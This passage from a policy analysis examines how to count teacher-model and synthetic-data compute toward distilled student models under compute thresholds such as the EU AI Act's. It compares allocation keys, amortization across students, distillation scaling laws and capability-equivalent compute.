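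break-even number = energy for the teacher's outputs ÷ energy saved per student

For the 7-billion-parameter student, the break-even number for energy is about six. The students still differed in quality, with the distilled one retaining 79% of the teacher's scores and the ordinary one 90%.

Lambert and Luccioni exclude the teacher's own training from their count. They also treat the ordinary student as having no teacher, although one of its datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. By leaving out the energy used to write those solutions, they in effect apply the cut-off rule to public synthetic data. They recommend that developers report both the student's energy and the full pipeline's, and state how often they expect to reuse the teacher's outputs.

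*Compress-Distill* (2026) reports 44.8 kg of CO2e, which covers training its students and generating and compressing the teacher's reasoning. This matches the generation rule, applied to carbon emissions instead of compute.

| Study | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|
| Attieh and colleagues, small translation models | Counted | Counted in full |
| Attieh and colleagues, Qwen3 | Counted | Not counted |
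| Lambert and Luccioni | Counted, and divided among students that share them | Not counted |
| *Compress-Distill* | Counted | Not counted |

#### Dividing training from use

Other studies and standards address how to divide a model's footprint between training and use. The division also matters for student models, because generating text for a student is one use of a teacher model.

*Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) would assign each batch of a model's work a share of the resources used to train the model, run its developers' experiments and manufacture the chips. A student's developer that bought a teacher's text would then take on some of the teacher's training. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, separates training from use in its SCI for AI standard, which has one score for providers, covering development and training, and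 another for consumers, covering running and monitoring the model. According to the foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, it has ratified the standard, which extends an ISO method for measuring software's carbon emissions. The foundation chose these boundaries to match what each party can do to reduce emissions. If the student's developer counts as a consumer of the teacher, the teacher's training stays in the provider's score.

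Several recent assessments stop before the model is put to use. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) follows a French specification with seven phases, starting with data. The assessment runs from data acquisition to model validation, but counts only impacts for which the model's developers were responsible. It would therefore probably exclude the energy another organisation used to generate a dataset. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) is broader, covering development, training, use and hardware manufacture, and criticises the usual practice of reporting only the final training run.

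Some published totals can't be divided between training and use. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, reports a single figure of 20.4 kilotonnes of CO2e for training Mistral's models and 18 months of their use. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates training emissions for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, but leaves the attribution of emissions among the parties involved to a more complete assessment.

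### Why a threshold does not have to add up

When accountants divide a facility's emissions among its products, the GHG Protocol requires the shares to add up to 100%. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever product it is assigned to, so footprints that omit emissions or count them twice misstate the damage.

The requirement that shares add up to 100% makes much less sense for a threshold meant to find dangerous models. A dairy can sell a litre of milk only once, but ten students can train on the same 2 trillion tokens, and each learns as much as if it were the only one. Dividing the teacher's training compute among them lowers each student's count without making any of them less capable. A regulator can reasonably count all or none of the teacher's training compute toward each student, even though the ten shares would then total 1,000% or zero.

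The choice of method also matters more when there is a threshold. Changing the allocation key from mass to price lowers the milk's footprint by 13%, which hardly matters on a label, but a similar change can decide whether a model is regulated. GHG Protocol advises companies to try several methods, look at the range of results and disclose which method they chose. For the example student, the EU threshold falls within that range, so the law has to specify the method. Otherwise, providers near the threshold would pick whichever method gave the lowest figure.

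## Dividing teacher and dataset compute among many students

A proportional share charges a student for only part of the compute it has in common with other models. Amortization is the same idea seen from the teacher's side, spreading the compute of one teacher or dataset over all the students that use it. The general formula is

student's count = own training + s × teacher's training + h × generation

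where s and h are fractions between 0 and 1. The own-run rule sets both to 0, the generation rule sets only h to 1, and full inheritance sets both to 1. A proportional share uses an allocation key instead:

s = this student's amount of the key ÷ the total for all users of the teacher

The fraction h works the same way for the dataset's users. It can differ from s, because a teacher usually has more uses than any one of its datasets. If every user takes its share, the shares add up to 1 and the rule counts each operation exactly once.

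A student with several teachers needs a separate term for each. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teachers, according to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), while in the Qwen3 family one large teacher trained several small students. If a specialized teacher serves only one student, there is no need to divide its compute, so its s is 1.

Some of the teacher's scoring cannot be shared either. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token. The scores are of little use to any other student, so h is 1 for that work. But *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that several uses can still share the compute that went into preparing the teacher.

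Researchers who report compute often leave out the teacher's training. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts the student's training, the teacher's scoring passes and the student's text generation but not the teacher's training, which amounts to setting s to 0. Attieh and colleagues tried both 0 and 1 in their carbon accounts and say that real cases may lie in between when a teacher serves several students, tasks or languages.

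### An equal split

Suppose the example teacher generates its 2 trillion tokens once, and several students like the one in the example all train on them. The teacher's training and the generation together took 4.96 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing this equally gives:

| Number of students | Share of the common compute (FLOP) | Each student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.96 × 10^25 | 5.14 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.48 × 10^25 | 2.66 × 10^25 |
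| 6 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| 7 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

Each student is above the EU threshold if there are six of them and below it if there are seven. In general, the students are below a threshold when

number of students > common compute ÷ (threshold − own training)

which is 6.05 here. (If the teacher writes fresh text for every student, as in the earlier example with eight students, the crossing comes one student later.)

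Adding the seventh student lowers the compute counts of the other six by 12%, even though their parameters, answers and risks stay the same. Similarly, if one company makes two students from a teacher and another makes twenty from an identical teacher, the students could be equally capable, but each of the first company's would have a count of 2.66 × 10^25 FLOP and each of the second's 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

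This is a serious flaw when the counts are compared with a threshold, but not when they are used to record resources. The seven students' counts add up to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, exactly the compute used for the teacher, the dataset and all seven students.

### Choosing the key

An equal split makes less sense when the students differ. Suppose the teacher has one student with 30 billion active parameters and six with 3 billion. Each student trains on 10 trillion tokens. The large one uses all 2 trillion tokens in the teacher's dataset, while each small one uses 500 billion. Their developer earns $70 million a year from the large student and $5 million from each small one. The teacher also serves customers and writes 100 trillion tokens before its developer retires it.

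| Allocation key | Large student's share of the teacher's training | Large student's total (FLOP) | Each small student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 14.3% | 8.9 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Teacher's tokens used | 40% | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Student's own training compute | 62.5% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Students' revenue | 70% | 3.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Fraction of the teacher's lifetime output | 0.8% | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 |

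The large student's count varies thirteenfold, and it exceeds the EU threshold under three of the five keys.

The equal split requires the least information, and it matches the Shapley value when every student needs the same teacher. But it assigns a small student a share about 40 times its own training compute.

Dividing the compute in proportion to the tokens each student trains on comes closest to measuring how much each student gained from the teacher. This method requires the developer to record which text went into which student, and the law must specify how to count repeated tokens. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* counts a token twice if a model trains on it twice. That is right for measuring the training itself, but a student usually learns less from the second pass. A student may also learn far more from a token of a worked solution to a hard problem than from a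 token of rewritten web text.

Under the own-compute key, every student's total is the same multiple of its own training compute, about 18 in this family, so the students rank in the same order as under the own-run rule. A developer can calculate the key from records it already has, but the key has little to do with the teacher. If each small student trained on twice as much text, the large student's total would fall from 3.3 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, even though neither the large student nor the teacher had changed.

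Dividing a teacher's compute among its students by revenue makes little sense for a safety threshold. A student that its developer gives away would be assigned none of the teacher's compute, even though anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. Revenue also changes every year, so the shares would too. Revenue does make sense for dividing a bill, since the developers whose students earn the most can pay the most.

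The lifetime-output key assigns the students' dataset 2% of the teacher's training compute, because the dataset is 2% of everything the teacher generated. The developer then divides that 2% and the generation compute among the students in proportion to the tokens each used. The students' totals are low because the key assigns the other 98% of the training compute to customers.

### When nobody knows how many students there will be

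The developer of the first student needs a count before it starts training, which may be years before the teacher's last student appears. Suppose seven students like the one in the example come out one at a time, all trained on the same dataset. An equal split could handle the unknown number in several ways:

| Method | First student at its release | First student after the seventh appears | Seventh student |
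|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a fixed number, here ten | 6.8 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Restate all counts at each release | 5.14 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| Charge the first student in full | 5.14 × 10^25 | 5.14 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^24 |

#### A fixed number

If the developer chooses the number of students to divide by, the count is only as accurate as its forecast. A developer that expects ten students and makes four will have reported 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for each, although an equal split among four gives 1.42 × 10^25. About 3 × 10^25 FLOP of the common compute would not appear in any student's count. The European Commission lets providers estimate compute before training is complete, but this estimate would be too low by a factor of two, far outside the 30% margin.

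A legislature could avoid forecasts by fixing the divisor in law. With a divisor of ten, the rule would become "own training plus a tenth of the common compute", which a developer can calculate early and never has to revise. The shares would no longer add up to the total, but a threshold doesn't require that. However, if a teacher were built to serve one student, nine-tenths of its compute would go uncounted. The choice of divisor would also decide many cases by itself, since the example student is above 10^25 with any divisor up to six and below it with any higher one.

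#### Restatement

Restating the counts keeps them accurate, but a model's legal status could then change long after its release. The first six students would each be above 10^25 FLOP when released, and the provider would have to assess them for systemic risk. Once it released the seventh, all seven would be below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to specify whether the provider must still monitor the older models, and it would be odd for that duty to end.

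Restatement can also raise a count. Under the lifetime-output key, a student that used 2 trillion of the 100 trillion tokens its teacher was expected to generate has a total of 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a better model comes out and the developer retires the teacher after only 5 trillion tokens, the student's share of the teacher's training rises from 2% to 40%, and its total rises to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

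If the students belong to different companies, one company's compute count also depends on what the others do. A company that trained on an open teacher might never hear about most of the teacher's other students.

#### The first student in full

Charging the first student for all the teacher and dataset compute gives a final figure on the day of release, and the counts add up to the compute actually used. But the counts for two identical students can differ by a factor of 29. The developer can also change the counts greatly by choosing the order of release. If a 3-billion-parameter student comes first, it is charged 4.98 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 30-billion-parameter student released a week later is charged only for its own 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

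A compromise is to divide the common compute by the number of students so far and leave each student's count unchanged afterwards, which avoids forecasts and revisions. The first student's count would be 5.14 × 10^25 FLOP, the second's 2.66 × 10^25 and the seventh's 8.9 × 10^24. Added together, the family's counts would include the common compute about 2.6 times, which is harmless for a threshold. Later students would still have lower counts than equally capable earlier ones.

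#### Counting the family

Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, because closely related models often behave alike and separate duties for each could be redundant. They do not work out how to do this. One approach for a teacher and its students would be to add up all the training and generation runs in the family, counting each run once. A family with seven students, like the one in the example, would total 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and an eighth student would raise the figure instead of lowering it.

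If the rules covered a family of models as a whole, nobody would have to choose an allocation key or predict the number of students. The provider would assess the family's most capable or most widely used members. This approach works best when one company makes all the models. If ten companies train students on the same teacher, it is unclear which of them should be responsible for the family.

### Teachers with customers

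Many teachers are also products, so dividing their training compute among students requires deciding how much to attribute to customer use. Suppose the example teacher powers a chatbot and has six students. An equal split that ignores the chatbot puts each student's total at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the chatbot as a seventh user of the teacher, but not of the dataset, lowers each student's total to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

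Customers make an even bigger difference under the revenue key. If the chatbot earns $900 million a year, the large student in the mixed family accounts for 7% of the revenue from the teacher and its students, instead of 70% of the students' revenue. Its total compute falls from 3.7 × 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Keys that include customers would, awkwardly, give the smallest shares to students of the most capable models, because those models tend to attract the most customers. If the teacher generated 1,000 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion, the share of its training compute assigned to the students' dataset would fall from 2% to 0.2%. A student of a popular frontier model could have a lower compute count than a student of a mediocre model that few people used.

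When a company buys text from another company's teacher, the price can be used to roughly estimate the buyer's share of the teacher's training compute. Casper and colleagues would accept estimates of a closed model's compute based on what is known about the model and the market value of computing. The $3 million price in the earlier example would buy 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes 1.6 × 10^24 of that, which leaves at most 2.7 × 10^24 for training, or 5.6% of the teacher's training compute. But the price also has to cover staff and profit, and a seller that wants to win customers may not try to recover the cost of training at all.

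### Datasets with many users

Dataset compute is easier to divide among students than teacher compute when the dataset's owner keeps it private, because the owner knows every student that has used it. However, the EU guidance does not provide for dividing it. Read literally, the guidance counts all of the generation compute toward each of seven students that share a private dataset.

This makes little difference with the original dataset, since each student has 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP under the guidance and would have 2.0 × 10^24 if the students shared the generation compute. It matters much more if the developer keeps only a tenth of the teacher's output. Each of the seven students then has 1.78 × 10^25 FLOP under the guidance, well over the threshold, but would have only 4.1 × 10^24 if they shared the generation compute. The Commission's approach is better for a threshold.

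For a public dataset, the number of users is unknown and may keep growing for years. Download figures do not help much, since one company may download a dataset many times and another may train ten models on a single copy. Lambert and Luccioni recommend publishing teachers' outputs through registries that record how they were generated and how much energy that took. A registry could also record compute. A student's developer could then look up how much compute there is to divide, but would not know how many ways to divide it unless users also had to register.

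The Commission and Casper and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the share to zero. For a popular dataset, that is close to what a proportional share would give. Once three students like the one in the example use the 2 trillion tokens, each student's share of the generation compute is at most 30% of its own training compute, which is within the error the Commission tolerates. About 92 such students would have to use the dataset before a share of the teacher's training compute could be ignored as well. Setting the share to zero is least accurate for a published dataset that only one developer ever uses.

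### What Busbridge and colleagues measured

How many students a teacher needs before it is worth training is partly an empirical question. The most detailed evidence comes from Busbridge and colleagues, who fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. They used three kinds of experiment:

- Six teachers with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, taught students of many sizes at fixed levels of student compute.
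- Students of four sizes, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, learned from teachers whose size and training length varied at fixed levels of teacher compute.
- Ten teachers taught students of five sizes, each for at least four lengths of training.

Teachers and students trained on different parts of the same dataset. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, without seeing which word actually came next. The researchers varied the teacher's size and training length separately, which let them show that only the teacher's prediction error mattered.

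#### The law

For ordinary training, they fitted a standard scaling law to another 73 runs. It predicts a model's error L from its parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data. For a student, the law is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c0) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d1 × L_0))^(1/f1)]^(−c1 × f1) × (A′ ÷ N_S^α′ + B′ ÷ D_S^β′)^γ′

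L_S is the student's error, L_T is the teacher's, and L_0 is the error the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The fitted values are:

| Law | Values |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | E = 1.220, A = 3,355, B = 18,186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431, γ = 0.452 |
| Distillation | A′ = 2,243, B′ = 24,181, α′ = 0.321, β′ = 0.637, γ′ = 0.764, c0 = 2.549, c1 = 522.6, f1 = 0.090, d1 = 1.315 |

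Everything after L_T in the student's law is the gap between student and teacher. If the teacher is weak compared with the student, the expression in square brackets brings the gap close to zero, and the student ends up about as good as its teacher. As the teacher improves, the gap widens. Eventually it widens faster than the teacher improves, and the student gets worse. The law fits the observed errors to within about 1%.

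Under the law for ordinary training, a student with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted error of 2.37. This falls to 2.29 with a teacher whose error is 2.10, and to 2.26 with a teacher whose error is 1.90. By the same laws and the six-operation rule, the first teacher takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train and the second about 3 × 10^22. The better teacher therefore takes 15 times as much compute as the other, while its student's error is about 1% lower. Any key that passes on a fixed fraction of the teacher's compute would give the better teacher's student a compute count many times higher.

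In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) found the same weak link between a teacher's compute and its value. They trained 24 teachers and used each to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. A teacher of the same size, trained on 300 billion tokens, raised the student's average benchmark score by 4.3%. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same number of tokens took almost five times the compute to train but raised the score by only 2.8%.

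Lu and Liu also found that a teacher weaker than the student can help if the student learns from the real next word as well as from the teacher. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the score by 1.3%. However, they compared students trained on equal numbers of tokens, which leaves out the compute for training and running the teacher. That adds nearly 40% to the student's compute. In their results, ordinary training on 60% more text raised the score of a model of the same size by 4 or 5%, so for a single student, spending the extra compute on ordinary training would probably have helped at least as much.

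#### Who pays for the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues then asked how best to spend a given amount of compute on a student of a given size. They compared distillation with ordinary training under four assumptions about what the budget has to cover:

| The budget covers | Typical case | Distillation compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | The teacher exists and its logits are stored | Better, up to a limit |
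| Student's training and teacher's scoring | The teacher exists but has to score new text | Better, up to a limit |
| Student's training and teacher's training | A new teacher, with logits stored for many students | Worse |
| All three | A new teacher for one student | Worse |

The limit rises with the student's size, so larger students benefit from distillation over a wider range of budgets. Ordinary training eventually matches distillation because the student's size sets a minimum error that no teacher can reduce.

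They report that distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a given error took about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and that distilling a 10-billion-parameter student took about half. They say these savings apply when the budget covers all three items, but this contradicts their finding that distillation is always less efficient in that case. The figures probably belong to the case where an existing teacher has to score new text.

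The best teacher also depends on which compute the budget covers. If it covers only the scoring, a small teacher trained for an extremely long time uses the least compute. In the calculation, the teacher's training data reached the upper limit of 10^17 tokens. If the budget covers only the training of the two models, the best teacher has the usual balance of size and data for its compute.

Busbridge and colleagues state the result for a new teacher with one student more cautiously in the published version's abstract, calling ordinary training "generally preferable". They calculated only the cases where a student's budget includes all of the teacher's training or none of it, and did not work out how many students would justify training a new teacher.

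### How many students make a teacher worthwhile

Their laws give a rough answer for the student with 1 billion parameters. Without a teacher, it would have to train on about 48 billion tokens instead of 20 billion to reach an error of 2.29, so the teacher saves about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the teacher takes 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and scoring the 20 billion tokens takes another 1.7 × 10^20. If every student reuses the stored logits, the total savings exceed the compute used for training and scoring with the fourteenth student. If the teacher has to score new text for each student, scoring takes about as much compute as the student saves, so the savings practically never make up for the compute used to train the teacher.

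Lambert and Luccioni's break-even numbers for energy, which leave out the teacher's training, fall as the students get larger, because each larger student saves more:

| Student's parameters | Students needed to recover the energy for logits | Students needed to recover the energy for text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | About 10 | About 11 |
| 7 billion | 5 to 6 | About 6 |
| 13 billion | About 4 | 2 to 3 |

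These break-even points account only for energy. The distilled 1-billion-parameter students were slightly better than the ordinary ones. At 13 billion parameters, however, students trained on the teacher's text reached 85% of the teacher's scores, while those trained the ordinary way reached 99%.

The break-even number is also the number of students at which an equal split happens to match a student's ability. At that point, a student's own training compute plus its share of the teacher's equals the compute that ordinary training would have needed for the same result. An equal split gives too high a figure when there are fewer students and too low a figure when there are more. At the 60% saving that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the example student matches an ordinary model trained on 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. An equal split gives that figure when the teacher has about 18 students, more than twice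 that figure with six, and about half of it with a hundred.

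## Capability-equivalent compute

Capability-equivalent compute is an estimate of how much compute a developer would have needed to train a model as good as the student without a teacher. The estimate is based on the student's ability, regardless of how much compute went into the student and its teacher. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students gives a figure that matches a student's ability only if the teacher happens to have the right number of students.

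### Reading the figure off a curve

The regulator first tests a group of models trained without teachers, whose training compute it knows, and plots their scores against their compute to get a reference curve. It then gives the student the same tests and finds the point on the curve that matches the student's score. The compute at that point is the student's count.

Suppose the curve gives 50 points at 10^24 FLOP and rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Then

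capability-equivalent compute = 10^24 × 10^((score − 50) ÷ 10)

If the example student scores 64, its count is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14 times its own training compute and well above the EU threshold. The table also shows what happens if better training methods cut the compute needed for any score by two-thirds.

| Model | Score | Count on the original curve (FLOP) | Count after methods improve (FLOP) |
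|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with the student's own training compute | 52.6 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Model at the EU threshold on the original curve | 60 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Example student | 64 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Example teacher | 66.8 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The score of 64 is an assumption. If distillation saved 60% of the compute, as in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the student would score 56.5 and have a count of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

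This measure avoids several problems with adding up operations. A student that performs worse than its teacher always has a lower count than the teacher, whereas full inheritance gives it a higher one. The count also stays the same if the teacher is used to train more students, is transferred to another company or has most of its text discarded, and it can be calculated without identifying the teacher.

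But the count is very sensitive to the score. On this curve, one extra point raises the count by 26%, close to the margin of error that the European Commission allows, and three extra points double it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The idea comes from research on cheap ways to improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements on different tests, where five points might be a lot on one and very little on another. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

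1. Measure the performance of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C.
2. Apply the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that efficient training would have needed to reach the new performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

C′ is the capability-equivalent compute. The example student has a gain of 14. The 1-billion-parameter student discussed earlier has a gain of about 2.4 under the scaling laws that Busbridge and colleagues fitted.

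Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments. Most of the improvements they studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

Davidson and colleagues include one student model, Orca, among their cases. Orca has 13 billion parameters, and its developers fine-tuned it on detailed explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to several million questions. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% as much compute as the original training, and the total was about 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, so Davidson and colleagues compared the two models' training compute. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's, so they assumed it was between 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by Orca's total gives a gain of between 4 and 24, and they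 chose about 10 as the midpoint.

Orca's own training compute is just under the lowest EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP, while its capability-equivalent compute is above that threshold across that range. But the top of the range is more than six times the bottom, and differences in the two models' design and training data could also explain part of the gain.

A gain measured at one model size may not hold at another. The same teaching method might give a small student a gain of 10 and a large one a gain of 2, so a regulator could not multiply every student's own training compute by a standard figure.

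### Effective compute in developers' safety policies

Anthropic used a similar measure to decide when to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023) defined "effective compute" as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. Distillation is one such improvement, so a student's effective compute is nearly the same as its capability-equivalent compute.

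The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. On the example curve, a fourfold increase corresponds to 6 points. The company also designed the tests to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger for full testing. It planned to use a weighted mix of relevant data, such as coding and science, to track effective compute during pre-training, but called the choice of method an open research question. Anthropic had no metric for gains from fine-tuning, so the policy required full testing once six months' worth of those gains had accumulated. A teacher's text used in pre-training could therefore have triggered testing by raising effective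 compute, while its worked solutions used in fine-tuning would have counted only towards the six-month threshold.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it no longer includes the trigger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, instead requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. The company must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A footnote on what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed still uses a related idea. If compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and progress at double speed would make it 81-fold.

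OpenAI also keeps its own safety tests separate from legal compute thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) is organised around areas of dangerous capability, such as biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses the compute thresholds in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements. It was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

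### Indices that could supply the curve

A single benchmark makes a poor reference curve because it distinguishes between models over only a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to join many benchmarks into one scale. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken tests B and C, their results on B link A and C. A statistical model can then estimate every test's difficulty and every model's ability together. Ability on this scale has risen steadily over time, although the method uses no information about dates or compute.

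Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this kind of estimate. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that evaluate AI, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. The audit's main results were in the same direction with a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but that index could be applied to only 55% of the papers. A small company's student model might not appear in either index until someone tested it.

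To turn such an index into a reference curve, a regulator would have to match the scores to training compute, which many leading developers do not disclose. It would also need models trained without teachers, which are becoming scarce as developers use more synthetic data. If the models on the curve had saved 60% of their compute by learning from teachers, the curve would understate the compute needed without a teacher, and the example student's count would fall from 2.5 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold.

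An index can be much less certain for some models than for others. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one capability number per model to track AI prices, and it pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that came on the market in the same month. This makes sense for a price index, but in a legal test it would mean that a student with few published results was judged partly on the performance of unrelated models.

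### How much of a teacher's ability a student keeps

Students' measured abilities vary with the task. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on two broad collections of tests, one of human exams and one of difficult reasoning problems. In the mathematics contest results mentioned earlier, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters did as well as a model with 235 billion. But Lambert and Luccioni's 7-billion-parameter student did worse when trained on a teacher's text than on the original datasets. On those results, its capability-equivalent compute would be lower than the compute for its own training, although a teacher had also written some of the original data.

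How a developer selects the teacher's text also matters. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model learned to solve coding puzzles from a larger model's solutions. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it trained on unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when a program first removed the wrong ones. Capability-equivalent compute would reflect this difference, almost none of which would show up in the student's own training compute.

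Davidson and colleagues also mention research suggesting that a student may improve only on tasks its training data covers, although Orca seemed to be an exception. If improvement is that narrow, a student's results on mathematics and coding are a poor guide to its other abilities, because developers can check a teacher's answers most easily in those subjects.

The share of a teacher's score that a student keeps can be a misleading guide to its capability-equivalent compute. On the example curve, the student keeps 96% of its teacher's score, but that score corresponds to only about half the teacher's compute. A score 85% as high as the teacher's would correspond to a tenth.

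### Weaknesses of the measure

The choice of tests and their weights can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose the example student scores 74 in mathematics and 54 in general knowledge. Its count is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP on the first test and 2.5 × 10^24 on the second. If the two tests are weighted equally, its score is 64, which puts it above the EU threshold. If mathematics makes up only a quarter of the total, the score falls to 59 and the count to 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

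Real improvements can be just as uneven. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning its PaLM models on carefully cleaned scientific text. Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute-equivalent gain at 5 on school mathematics problems and 1,700 on harder competition problems. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the estimate for the competition problems rose to 1.2 million. They consider some of these figures implausible, but a regulator would still have to specify both the tests and how a model takes them, because the estimate depends on both.

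One response is to report several scores. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* measures abilities in four areas, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, before combining them into a single measure of generality. A regulator could look at the separate scores first and examine any student model that was unusually strong in a dangerous area, regardless of its average.

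The count is also less reliable on saturated tests, where the best models already score close to the maximum. A tenfold increase in compute might add only one point there, so an error of one point would change the count tenfold. If the student scores higher than every model on the curve, the regulator has to guess how the curve would continue.

Developers can also influence the score. A teacher model can write thousands of problems in the style of a benchmark without copying any of its questions. If training on them raised a student's score by 8 points without improving its other abilities, the student's compute count would be more than six times too high. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could instead make the example student score 5 points lower, which would bring its count below 10^25 FLOP.

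#### The reference year

The fall to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in the earlier table puts the example student below the EU threshold, although the student has not changed. A regulator could prevent this by always using the same year's curve.

But a fixed curve would treat students more strictly than other models if the regulator applied it only to students. With the improved methods, a model trained without a teacher could also score 64 using 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That model would be below the threshold, while the student with the same score would be counted at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. To treat them alike, the regulator would have to use the current curve for students or apply the fixed curve to every model.

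#### No figure before training

A developer can estimate training compute before training a student, which Heim and Koessler consider an advantage. The developer cannot determine capability-equivalent compute that early, because it depends on the trained student's test score. The developer could forecast the score from smaller students, but the example student is only 4 points above the EU threshold, so a modest error could place it below.

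A safety margin like the one in Anthropic's first policy would help, but with a factor of six, the regulator would examine every model of this size, whether or not it had a teacher. A factor of six is 7.8 points on the example curve, so a developer would have to notify the regulator if it expected a student to score more than 52.2. An ordinary model with the same training compute would score 52.6.

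### Whether to convert capability into FLOP at all

A regulator that can measure capability may not need to convert it into compute. On the example curve, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to 60 points, so a rule for students whose equivalent compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP would cover the same models as a rule for students that score above 60. Converting the score introduces the curve's errors without adding information about the student.

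Researchers can use the conversion to compare gains on different tests, and it could help them check the other attribution rules. For example, if students generally had capability-equivalent compute two or three times their own training compute, a regulator would have good evidence that full inheritance overstates their abilities. A company can also use the conversion to decide when to test its next model, as Anthropic did.

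Capability-equivalent compute is less useful in law. It converts scores into FLOP, the unit of the existing legal thresholds, but the laws refer to computation used to train a model, and nobody performed the 2.5 × 10^25 operations in the example. A regulator could hardly adopt the measure just by reinterpreting those words. The legislature would have to amend the law, and it could then write in a test of capability instead.

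### The AI Act's direct routes

The EU AI Act already has such a test. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The example student could therefore be covered for its capabilities, even though its cumulative count is only 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

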